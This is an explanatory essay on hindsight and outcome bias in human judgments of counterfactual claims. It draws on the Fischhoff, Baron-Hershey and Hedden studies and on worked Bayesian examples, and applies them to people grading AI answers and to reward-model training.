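# Hindsight and outcome bias in human judgments of counterfactual claims

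## What it means to grade an answer about what would have happened

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened if some past event had been different, such as "the patient would have recovered if a doctor had seen him sooner." Courts weigh such claims when they decide whether a drug injured someone, historians make them about wars and elections, and AI systems now produce them on request. Nobody can observe events that did not happen, so anyone judging a counterfactual claim has to rely on indirect clues. One clue is how things actually turned out, but psychologists have found since the 1970s that this knowledge sways people more than it should. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict (hindsight bias), and they tend to rate a decision more highly if it ended well (outcome bias). Both errors matter to people who run or audit the grading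 of AI systems' answers, because developers use the grades to compare and train the systems.

### A patient who died in surgery

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students at the University of Pennsylvania a short written case. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another. The students rated the physician's decision in each.

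A small change turns this into a problem of grading AI answers. The man has died in surgery, and someone asks an AI system whether he would have been alive a year later without the operation. A person, the grader, has to judge how good the system's reply is. The question is counterfactual, meaning it asks what would have happened if some past event had been different. That event, here the operation, is the question's antecedent. The actual outcome is what really happened, which is that he died.

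The one-year limit is needed because, as Dawid and Musio (2021) point out in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, everyone dies eventually, so nobody can sensibly claim that a person would never have died without some exposure. A usable question about a death needs a date and a definite alternative. "Without the operation" could mean that the man put up with the pain, took drugs for it, or had the same operation a month later, and the right answer may differ between them. The alternative is also unclear in Dawid and Musio's own example, in which Juanita took 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. She could ask what would have happened with no drug, with 40 mg, or with two years of it.

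### Forecasts, averages and single cases

Before the operation, someone could have forecast whether the man would be alive in a year if he declined it. If he had declined, the answer would have been known a year later. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so a developer who collects enough of them can use them to score an AI system. Once the man has had the operation and died, no one can check whether he would have been alive a year later without it, because that year without surgery never happened.

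Dawid and Musio trace the difference to what is unknown. When Juanita starts taking Lipitor and wonders whether she will develop diabetes, the unknown is a future event. Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, both events are known, and the unknown is the relation between them, namely whether the drug caused the diabetes.

Questions about averages are easier, at least in principle. To find out whether bypass surgery lengthens the lives of men like this one, researchers can randomly assign some men to surgery and compare them with the rest. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a common way of ordering such questions, the "ladder of causation" that Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie proposed. The lowest rung covers associations, such as how often I take an aspirin when I have a headache. The middle rung covers the effects of doing something, which a trial measures.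 The top rung covers counterfactual questions, such as whether my headache would have subsided if I had taken an aspirin.

A trial can accurately measure how many patients survive on a drug without showing what would have happened to a particular patient without it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives an example. Half of all patients with a disease survive untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Since 80% survive on either drug, a trial that counted survivors would find the drugs equal. But a patient who died on the first drug would also have died untreated, while a patient who died on the second would have had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, because the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would survive without treatment.

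Courts face the same gap. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, the maker of Lipitor, over their diabetes. According to Dawid and Musio, they had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not shown the general effect for doses of 10 to 40 mg. It was willing to consider that effect for 80 mg, but in the two test cases the women's side had chosen, it found that nobody could establish what had caused the illness.

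### What could make an answer right

A counterfactual answer is accurate to the degree that it is close to what would have happened, or to the correct probability of that outcome. This standard is meaningful only if something makes one answer correct.

Most philosophers who have tried to say what makes such a claim true have started from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, calls this view the orthodoxy and argues against it. In Robert Stalnaker's version, "if the man had not had the operation, he would have been alive a year later" is true if he is alive a year later in the world most similar to ours in which he does not have it. David Lewis denied that there is always exactly one such world. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither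 possibility seems more similar to our world. In Lewis's version, the claim about the patient is true if some world in which he skips surgery and lives is more similar to ours than any world in which he skips surgery and dies. A grader who follows either version keeps the patient's age, heart and hospital as they were, takes away the operation, and changes nothing else without need, though how similar two worlds are is itself a matter of judgment.

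This explains what would make such a claim true but gives little help in finding out whether it is. Pearl's work supplies a procedure. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual as the result of three steps: inferring the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened (abduction), changing the antecedent (action), and working out what follows (prediction).

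Dawid and Musio write the model behind the procedure as $Y = f(X, U)$. For the patient, let $X$ be 1 if he has the operation and 0 if he does not, and let $Y$ be 1 if he is dead within the year and 0 if he is alive. $U$ stands for everything else about him that bears on whether he dies, such as the state of his heart. The records show that $X = 1$ and $Y = 1$. If a weak heart makes surgery more dangerous, then weak hearts are commoner among the men who die on the table than among all the men who go in, and so his death makes it likelier that his heart was weak. That is abduction. Action sets $X$ to 0 and leaves $U$ alone. Prediction works out $f(0, U)$ for every $U$ that is still possible and weights each by its probability. The result is the probability that he would have lived,

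$$\Pr\big(Y(0) = 0 \mid X = 1,\ Y(1) = 1\big),$$

where $Y(0)$ is his fate without the operation and $Y(1)$ his fate with it. The death therefore counts as evidence, and a good answer should take some account of it. How much depends on how far the 8% risk comes from hidden weakness, which is a matter for Bayes's theorem.

With a fully specified model, the procedure gives definite results. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a group of patients who went untreated and died, and concludes that treatment would have saved none of them. Real cases rarely come with such a model. Dawid and Musio call it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows $f$ and the distribution of $U$. They add that someone has to decide what stays the same in the imagined world, a choice they call "a matter of imagination rather than science". For example, several American states sued tobacco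 companies for hiding the dangers of smoking, and claimed the extra cost to their health services. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The claim makes sense only if one imagines people who live exactly as long as they did but in better health.

### Answers that nobody can check, and questions that may have none

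Suppose the man had a rare defect that made the anaesthetic fatal but would otherwise have done him no harm for decades. Then the question has a determinate answer: he would have been alive. A grader who marks "yes" as wrong has made a mistake, even if nobody ever learns of the defect and the mistake goes unnoticed.

More data on other patients may not expose a wrong answer about what would have happened to one patient. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that two models can agree about the effect of every intervention and still give different answers to counterfactual questions. If half the patients in a drug trial die with the drug and half die without it, the drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. Every trial would come out the same in both cases, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway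 in the first case and lived in the second. Researchers can never see the same person both with and without the drug, so the data typically confine the probability that the drug caused a death to a range, as Dawid and Musio show. Knowledge of how the drug works can narrow that range. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) likewise aims to estimate the probability that a vaccination caused a man's myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, because nobody can decide for certain whether it did.

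Other questions may have no answer. Hájek asks whether a fair coin in his pocket, which he never tossed, would have landed heads. In Stalnaker's original account, either "heads" or "tails" must be right, but Hájek cannot see what would make it right. Nothing in the world seems to fix the result of a toss that never happened. Some philosophers accept brute facts of this kind, and Hájek objects that they then need one for every conceivable antecedent. He would base the truth of counterfactuals on chance instead of similarity between possible worlds, which Stalnaker and Lewis use. On his account, an unqualified "would" claim is true only if the chance of the result, given the antecedent, was 1 shortly before the time of the antecedent. The claim "If I had tossed it, it is 50% probable that it would have landed heads" is true.

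A 55-year-old with heart disease severe enough for a bypass could die in any given year. By Hájek's standard, then, "he would have been alive" is strictly false, though reasonable as loose talk, while "he would very probably have been alive" can be exactly right. The relevant chance is the one that held just before the operation, for this man with his actual heart, including its hidden defects. His death on the table did not change that chance, but it is evidence of what the chance was, as it is in the three-step procedure.

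### What the grader goes on

A grader judges the AI's reply from its wording, whatever they know about hearts and surgery, the fact that the man died, and a feeling about whether the reply sounds right. They can't observe hidden defects or what would have happened otherwise.

Wording alone can mislead a grader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts two similar sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true in any world where an assassin killed Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" may well be false there. The patient's case allows the same contrast. "If he did not have the operation, something else killed him" must be true, since he is dead. "If he had not had the operation, something else would have killed him" is the disputed claim, and a hurried grader can confuse the two.

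Gerstenberg (2024) argues in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that people use background knowledge to simulate what would have happened. They take a rough mental model of the situation, remove or alter something in it, and play it forward, with some randomness wherever they are unsure. In one of his experiments, people watched animated balls collide. One group judged whether ball B would have missed a gate if ball A had not been there, and another judged whether A had caused B to go through. The two sets of judgments were almost perfectly correlated across 18 clips (0.96). In a separate study, Gerstenberg's team tracked viewers' eyes. When viewers were asked about causes or counterfactuals, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they were asked only how B had ended up.

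Most adults have watched many objects collide, and an experimenter can check their answers by deleting ball A and running the clip again. Few graders understand a diseased heart as well as they understand collisions. They can still picture the man at home a year later, or picture his funeral, and one will come to mind more easily. That ease contributes to plausibility, which is how likely or sensible an answer seems to a grader, whether or not it is accurate.

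Three known distortions enter at different moments of the grader's work:

- Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more predictable, once one knows it, than people without that knowledge judge it. It enters when the grader thinks back to the man's prospects before surgery. Whether it then favours "he would have died anyway" or "the operation killed him" depends on how the grader explains the death.
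- Outcome bias is rating the same decision or reasoning differently because it turned out well or badly. It enters if the AI's reply adds that the operation was a reasonable risk at 8%, and the grader marks that remark down because the man died.
- Mutability is how readily people imagine a feature of the past as having been different. It enters when the grader pictures the alternative. The question removes the operation, but a grader may find it more natural to picture a better surgeon.

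The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment rated a physician's decision, not an answer about what would have happened. Applying the result to AI grading is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because a grader also reviews someone's reasoning while knowing the outcome.

### How developers use the grades

The simplest kind of grade is a score. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models 220 what-if questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no official answers. Another AI model scores each reply from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the reply keeps to the premise and admits uncertainty, and separately checks whether the reply states each causal step. Human raters agreed closely with one another on the final scores (a correlation of 0.937) and somewhat less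 closely with the automatic grader (0.833). Wang and colleagues note that the scores measure coherence and support within the text, not whether the reply is right about what would have happened. Agreement between raters doesn't establish that either, because people who share a sense of what sounds right will agree whether or not they are accurate.

Developers also collect preferences by asking a grader to pick the better of two replies to the same question. For the dead patient, one reply might say that the operation killed him and that without it he would have lived to about 65. The other might say that without it he would very probably have been alive, though a little less surely than other men with his diagnosis, because his death suggests a weaker heart. The cautious reply is closer to what the three-step procedure would give. The confident one is easier to read, so a grader in a hurry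 may well choose it, and only the choice is recorded.

Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of replies that graders tended to pick. They then train the AI system to write replies that score highly. A grader's choice about one dead patient can therefore affect the system's answers to counterfactual questions that no grader has seen.

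## Whether to tell graders what actually happened: hindsight bias

A developer who wants people to grade replies about the heart patient has to decide whether to tell them that he died. Graders who know may feel that his death was inevitable and overrate a reply that says he would have died within the year anyway. Graders who don't know lack evidence about the state of his heart that the best answer depends on. Either choice leads to errors, so the developer needs some idea of how large they are. Psychology experiments have measured the first error. The error from hiding the outcome varies by case, but simple arithmetic is enough to calculate it for this patient.

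### The British and the Gurkhas

Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known of these experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event that few of them would know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their way of fighting, and the British commanders had learned to fight on the plains.

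Fischhoff listed four possible endings below the passage and randomly divided the readers into five groups. One group read only the passage and the list. For each of the other four, he added a last sentence to the passage that presented a different ending as true. The British had won, so three of these four groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

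| Ending | Estimate by readers who did not know the ending | Estimate by readers who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, including a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, which gave him 24 endings to compare. In all 24, readers who believed that an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than readers who had no such information. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. Believing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and the effect was greater for endings that had seemed unlikely. Only about 2% of readers gave the ending a probability of 100%.

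These readers may have answered a different question from the one Fischhoff intended, so in a second experiment he asked 80 other students, all of whom had read an ending, to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". They could hardly do it. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of readers who did not know it, which was not significantly different from the earlier 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

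The third experiment comes closest to a grader's job, which often includes judging whether the physician or the AI system could have seen something coming. Graders who know the outcome will credit others with foresight they did not have. But Fischhoff's readers estimated the chance of something that could have happened in the world as it was. He never asked them to change a past event and work out the consequences, which is an important difference from grading counterfactual answers.

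### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and reported an average $d$ of 0.39, where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 with groups of equal size corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.35. At a $d$ of 0.39, about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the typical person who doesn't.

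Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would decide differently because of the bias. The minimum was 0%, and the maximum was between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. A developer who collects thousands of grades has more reason to worry about this than a single juror does, because the graders' errors lean the same way, so hiring more graders does not cancel them out.

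Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found a $d$ of 0.60, 1.5 times the average in the 2004 meta-analysis. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people learn a study's result and judge how likely it is to recur. That replication had 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

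Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew an ending and people who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint. Taken as printed, it excludes zero, and its upper end is just below the average in the older literature. Seda and colleagues conclude that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly, but their numbers fit a weak effect better than no effect.

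The atlas's other failure, by Pinto in 2024, probably isn't independent of the study by Seda and colleagues. Both tested whether symptoms of depression alter the effect, and the atlas quotes their main results in almost the same words. That would leave one large success and one near-miss.

It is unclear why the two teams got such different results. The emotional tone of the material can't be the reason, because Chen and colleagues found a strong effect with the same neutral stories. Seda and colleagues point to tone because Fischhoff's endings are neutral, while other researchers had linked depression to hindsight bias using events that mattered to people. Sample size explains part of the difference at most. If the Brazilian team used Fischhoff's five groups, each comparison had fewer than 90 people per group and would miss an average-sized effect about one time in four. That could account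 for some of the non-significant results but not for the small pooled estimate. Translation may matter, since a few words in a short passage decide how surprising an ending is. Nationality may matter too, though the cross-cultural results in *Hindsight Bias Around the World* conflict. A developer can reasonably take the effect to be real, but a particular pool of graders may not show it at the textbook size.

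### How an outcome comes to look inevitable

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people work an outcome into what they know about an event as soon as they hear it, which changes the meaning of the earlier facts. He had asked his readers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that the British officers had become cautious only after some sharp defeats. Readers who did not know the ending rated its importance at 4.3, compared with 5.8 among readers who believed that the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. To someone who knows that the British won, those defeats look like a lesson that led to the victory. The students whom Fischhoff had asked to ignore the ending still rated the facts to match it.

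Once people have rearranged the story around its ending, they find it easy to explain that ending and hard to picture another. Many people judge how probable something is by how easily they can think of a way for it to happen, so the actual ending comes to seem likely. Fischhoff compares this to tracing a maze from the exit back to the entrance, which hides the places where someone coming in could have gone wrong. People may also start their estimate at 100%, because the thing did happen, and then lower it too little. Fischhoff found that students who knew an ending gave more reasons for their guesses about other people's judgments than students who didn't know it.

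Replies from an AI system usually contain an explanation already, which may increase graders' hindsight bias. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues raise the concern that people who learn a research result along with an explanation become more biased towards the result than people who learn the result alone. A fluent paragraph on why a man with advanced heart disease could not have survived the year may bias a grader in the same way.

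Memory adds to the bias when someone made an estimate before learning the outcome. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias* models this as sensible guesswork by people who can't recall their estimate and reconstruct it using the outcome as a clue. The model also reproduces the experimental finding that the outcome biases memory only when it seems plausible.

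There is evidence that the same process makes people better informed. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to estimate how much sugar various foods contain, showed them some of the true values, and then asked them to recall their first estimates and to judge new foods. The bias in memory went together with better estimates for the new foods, confirming earlier work on the populations of countries. This applies less fully to graders, because most never make an estimate before they learn the outcome and so have no earlier number to misremember. They are affected instead by the rewritten story and how easy it is to explain.

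In *Counterfactuals, Causal Attributions, and the Hindsight Bias*, Neal Roese and James Olson (1996) found that "if only" thoughts can strengthen hindsight bias. Someone who thinks "if only he had refused the operation, he would have lived" has found a cause of the death and can therefore explain it, which makes the death seem more predictable. Graders of counterfactual answers have to think this way, so they may be more exposed to the bias than Fischhoff's readers were, although Roese and Olson did not study grading.

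If the grader attributes the man's death to his diseased heart, the death still seems inevitable without the operation, because his heart would have been diseased anyway. The grader then overrates the answer "he would have died anyway". If the grader attributes the death to the operation, it seems inevitable only once the surgeon had begun, and the grader overrates the answer that he would certainly have lived.

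Questions about history probably produce the "anyway" error more often, because the more causes a reader sees in hindsight, the less any single one seems to matter. Suppose someone asks whether the British would still have beaten the Gurkhas if Major-General Ochterlony, the only commander to avoid defeat in the early fighting, had lost like the others. A reader who now attributes the victory to British resources, determination and newly learned caution can remove Ochterlony and still have enough causes to explain a victory.

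### Precautions and missed tumours

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on a question that civil juries face. A city had to decide whether to pay for someone to watch a drawbridge that might block a river and cause a flood. Some participants saw only what the city knew at the time, and 76% of them concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others read the same material but also learned that a flood had occurred, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution, although they were told to judge by what the city could have foreseen. Support for the precaution was therefore 24% in the first group and 57% in the second. Some of that difference may come from the change of role, since the first group was planning for a city and the second was judging it.

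An AI system's reply about such a flood could claim both that the city could not have foreseen it and that a watchman would have prevented it. The experiment is directly relevant to how graders would treat the first claim. The second is counterfactual, and knowing about the flood may help a grader judge it, for instance by revealing how fast the water rose.

The problem arises in medicine when a radiologist has overlooked a tumour. Once colleagues know that the patient has cancer, and where it is, they can find a shadow on the old image. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, recount a malpractice suit of this kind. The defence argued that nobody could have read the image correctly without knowing the location, and that radiologists who said they would have seen the cancer were showing hindsight bias. The jury's view is also easy to understand, since the shadow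 was visible, and the plaintiff received more than $800,000.

Lehner and Yeo are concerned with hospitals that give radiologists an AI system to help them read images. After a missed cancer, the hospital's reviewers will ask whether the radiologist would have found it without the AI, which is a counterfactual question about a single case. In Lehner and Yeo's invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The radiologist would miss 55 of these cancers without the AI and misses 40 with it. She would have caught 10 of those 40 on her own and missed the other 30 anyway. So when reviewers pick one of the 40 and ask whether she would have caught it alone, the right answer is a 25% chance.

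They expect experts to go far above that. Doctors are overconfident about their own accuracy, and hindsight makes the tumour look obvious, so after an error involving the AI they may be sure that "they would not have made that mistake". Lehner and Yeo estimate the effect on the hospital. They value the patients' results at 0.40 per case with the AI and 0.18 without it. They then subtract 30 for each cancer that the AI caused someone to miss, because of lawsuits and reprimands, and assume that reviewers discover 80% of these. They add only 5 for each cancer that the AI helped to find, and assume that reviewers notice 1% of those. The value to the hospital falls to about 0.15, less than without the AI, although more patients get the right diagnosis.

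Nearly all of the loss, 0.24, comes from the 10 cancers in 1,000 patients that the radiologist would have caught alone. If hindsight led reviewers to blame the AI for 20 of the 40 misses instead of 10, the loss would double to 0.48 and the value to the hospital would fall below zero, even though every patient's outcome was the same. These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure how often reviewers make the mistake. But an AI system's answer may contain a claim like the radiologist's "I would have seen it", and a grader who looks at the image with the tumour circled will probably agree with it.

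### How much the death should change the answer

The man's death is still evidence about his heart, and invented but plausible figures show how much it can be worth.

| | Frail patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 20% | 80% |
| Die in the operation | 30% | 2.5% |
| Alive after a year without the operation | 60% | 95% |

Suppose that nobody could tell beforehand which patients were frail, and that among equally frail men, whether a man would die in surgery is independent of whether he would survive the year without it. The overall risk of the operation is $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.025 = 0.08$, the 8% the physician knew about.

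Before the operation, the chance that the man would be alive after a year without it is

$$0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.88.$$

Then he dies in surgery. Of the 8% of patients who die, 6 percentage points are frail and 2 are not, so the chance that he was frail is now $0.06 / 0.08 = 75\%$. The answer to "would he have been alive a year later without the operation?" becomes

$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.95 \approx 0.69.$$

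The death is evidence that he was frail, and it justifies the drop from 88% to 69%. If he had survived the operation, the chance that he was frail would have fallen to 15% and the answer would have risen to about 90%.

A grader who doesn't know about the death will expect an answer near 88% and prefer a reply of 88% to one of 69%. That grader would be wrong by 19 points, even if careful and unbiased. A grader who knows about the death can also go wrong, but only the part of the shift below 69% counts as bias. With these figures, even a man who was certainly frail had a 60% chance of living out the year, so an estimate below 60% is unreasonable. "He would probably have died anyway" is therefore a bad answer, and a grader who gives it top marks has been influenced too much by the outcome.

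Graders could also shift too little. Frail patients die in the operation twelve times as often as others, so the death multiplies the odds that the man was frail by 12. Fischhoff's readers, on average, only doubled the odds of an ending when they believed it had happened. The two numbers concern different judgments, but they are a reason not to assume that people who know the outcome always overreact. In this case, graders who know the outcome would have to overshoot by more than 19 points to do worse than graders who don't. If they overshot by 10.8 points, Fischhoff's entire average shift, they would still be closer to the right answer than graders who don't know.

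Graders are better off not knowing the outcome when it gives little evidence about the alternative. If the man had died of an allergy to the anaesthetic that had nothing to do with his heart, the answer would have stayed at 88% after his death, and knowing of the death could only have misled a grader. The death matters to the extent that it is evidence of something, such as frailty, that would also have affected him without the operation.

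The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent. Without that assumption, the same table is compatible with any answer from 0% to 100%, because survival rates can't show whether the men who die in surgery are the ones who would have died that year anyway. The earlier drug examples had the same problem. A grader who thinks the man would have died anyway may therefore have done the arithmetic correctly but assumed a closer link between the risks. Unless whoever sets up the grading states the assumed link in writing, there is no figure to measure bias against.

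The right number also depends on how the question is worded. If the user asked what the man's chances without surgery had looked like to his physician, the answer is 88%, and a grader who marks it down because he died is showing hindsight bias. If the user asked whether he would have lived without surgery, given that he died during it, the answer is 69%, and the grader needs to know about the death.

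### Whether hindsight bias is a mistake at all

The calculation leaves one thing unchanged by the death: the 8% risk that the physician faced. Most psychologists would say that anyone who raises that figure afterwards is biased. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, disagrees. He defines hindsight bias by what people believe about evidence. Let $ES_A(H)$ be the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the evidence that some person $A$ had beforehand supports a hypothesis $H$. On one of his two definitions, you show hindsight bias if learning that $H$ is true raises your expectation of that degree:

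$$\mathbb{E}[ES_A(H) \mid H] > \mathbb{E}[ES_A(H)].$$

Hedden argues that it is often rational to think an outcome was more foreseeable after learning that it happened. One of his reasons is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence that the people involved had. A railway worker or a therapist will have seen many things that a short summary for a jury leaves out. Evidence tends to point towards the truth, so after a train derails, it is reasonable to think it more likely that the railway had seen signs of danger.

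This effect can be large, as the example of the heart patient shows. Suppose, contrary to the assumption above, that the physician could see from the man's chart whether he was frail, but the grader has not seen the chart. The physician then saw a risk of 30% if the man was frail and 2.5% if he was not. Before learning the outcome, the grader should expect that risk to be 8% on average. After learning that the man died, the grader should think it 75% likely that the chart showed frailty, which raises the expected risk to about 23%. This 15-point rise looks like severe hindsight bias, but it is the correct inference from the man's death.

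Hedden's other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. He imagines an analyst who is studying data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. Unsure which is right, the analyst settles on 0.5. Then the exposed person turns out to have the cancer. The analyst can now be almost certain that 0.999 was the right result, and therefore that the data had strongly supported cancer all along.

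If Hedden is right, jurors who know the outcome may judge the earlier evidence better than jurors who don't, and attempts to remove hindsight bias could make verdicts worse. He concedes that people can shift their judgments further than the evidence warrants, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

Legal scholars had been making similar points. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, distinguishes misjudging one's own earlier estimate from using an outcome to infer what somebody else must have thought, and argues that the second can be rational. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts should sometimes admit information about outcomes, because a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, defends even people who misremember their own estimates, because people often have no clear idea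 how confident they were, and the fact that something happened is some reason to think they had leaned towards expecting it.

A reader commenting on *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* objected that the probability someone assigned last month is a fixed fact, and it makes no sense to report today's better-informed probability in its place. The objection is strong when the person remembers the number or wrote it down, but weaker when they have to guess it, because the outcome can then be a fair clue to what it was.

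Gerken's (2024) *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* is the main published reply to Hedden. Gerken restates Hedden's insights as two principles and argues that psychologists have often recognised these principles and used them to explain their results. He concludes that there is ample evidence of real bias and that psychologists do not generally find bias where there is none.

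Hedden's point about missing evidence has little force against Fischhoff's experiments, because Fischhoff asked what a passage supported, and his readers had the passage in front of them. In the second experiment, readers who knew the ending only had to say what they would have answered without knowing it. Their estimates were off by 9.2 points from the answers of similar readers who did not know it. Hedden can still say that the readers were unsure what the passage supported, and it would be hard to show that they were not.

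Fischhoff's numbers also allow a rough test of whether his readers' shifts were coherent. If people reason coherently, their present estimate equals the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible report, weighted by how likely they think each report is. In the heart example, 69% after a death and 90% after a survival average out to 88%, because survival is much more common. For a British victory in the Gurkha war, the weighted average across the four groups who had read an ending is 38%, against 34% among readers who did not know the ending. For the other three endings, the pairs are 21% and 21%, 28% and 32%, and 13% and 12%. With about 20 readers in each group, gaps of that size could easily be chance. But the test is lenient, because readers who had called every reported ending certain would also have passed it.

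The direction of the shift therefore cannot show whether Fischhoff's readers were irrational, and there is no standard for judging its size. Fischhoff accepted this in the original paper. Nobody can say what the true probability of a British victory was, and a judge who had seen several identical wars would be right to learn from the result of another. Fischhoff believed his readers had shifted more than such learning would justify, but he based that belief on historians' impressions and on how little his readers noticed the shift.

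How strongly Hedden's argument applies to graders depends on how much information they receive about the case. A grader who gets a two-line summary of the heart case has good reason to suspect that the physician knew more, and should revise the 8% upwards on learning of the death. A grader with the chart, the test results and the published risk tables has much less reason to do so, and any large revision in that case is probably bias.

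## Keeping the grade separate from how things turned out: outcome bias

Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems to have been, while outcome bias changes how good a decision, or an argument for it, seems to have been. A grader who has the heart patient's chart and the published risk tables may still put the risk of his operation at 8% after learning that he died. That grader has no hindsight bias, but may show outcome bias by marking down a reply that calls the operation a reasonable risk.

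Hindsight bias and outcome bias often occur together, because someone who comes to think the death was likely will also think less of the decision to operate. Baron and Hershey separated them by telling their students the odds. If everyone knows that 8% of patients die, the death shouldn't lower the rating by making the operation look riskier. Any remaining gap between ratings after a death and ratings after a success is probably a direct effect of the outcome, though it could also come from students who didn't believe the 8% figure.

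### The same operation with two endings

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Zero meant that operating and not operating were equally good. Each student rated both versions of the heart case, with other cases in between. The decision maker was the physician in some versions and the patient in others.

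*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version.

| Who decided | Study | Average rating, operation succeeded | Average rating, operation failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
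| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The gaps in the replication correspond to a $d$ of 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, two to three times the average $d$ of 0.39 for hindsight bias. Part of the increase over 1988 probably comes from the change in design. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, and in 46% of the pairs they rated both versions the same. In the replication, people read only one version, so they had no earlier rating to repeat. Aiyer and colleagues also had everyone answer questions about the case before rating it, including whether the operation had succeeded, and they acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the outcome.

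The replication covers a single medical story. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. In the replication, average ratings after a failed operation were lower than after a successful one but still above zero, meaning that participants on average thought operating had been slightly better than not operating.

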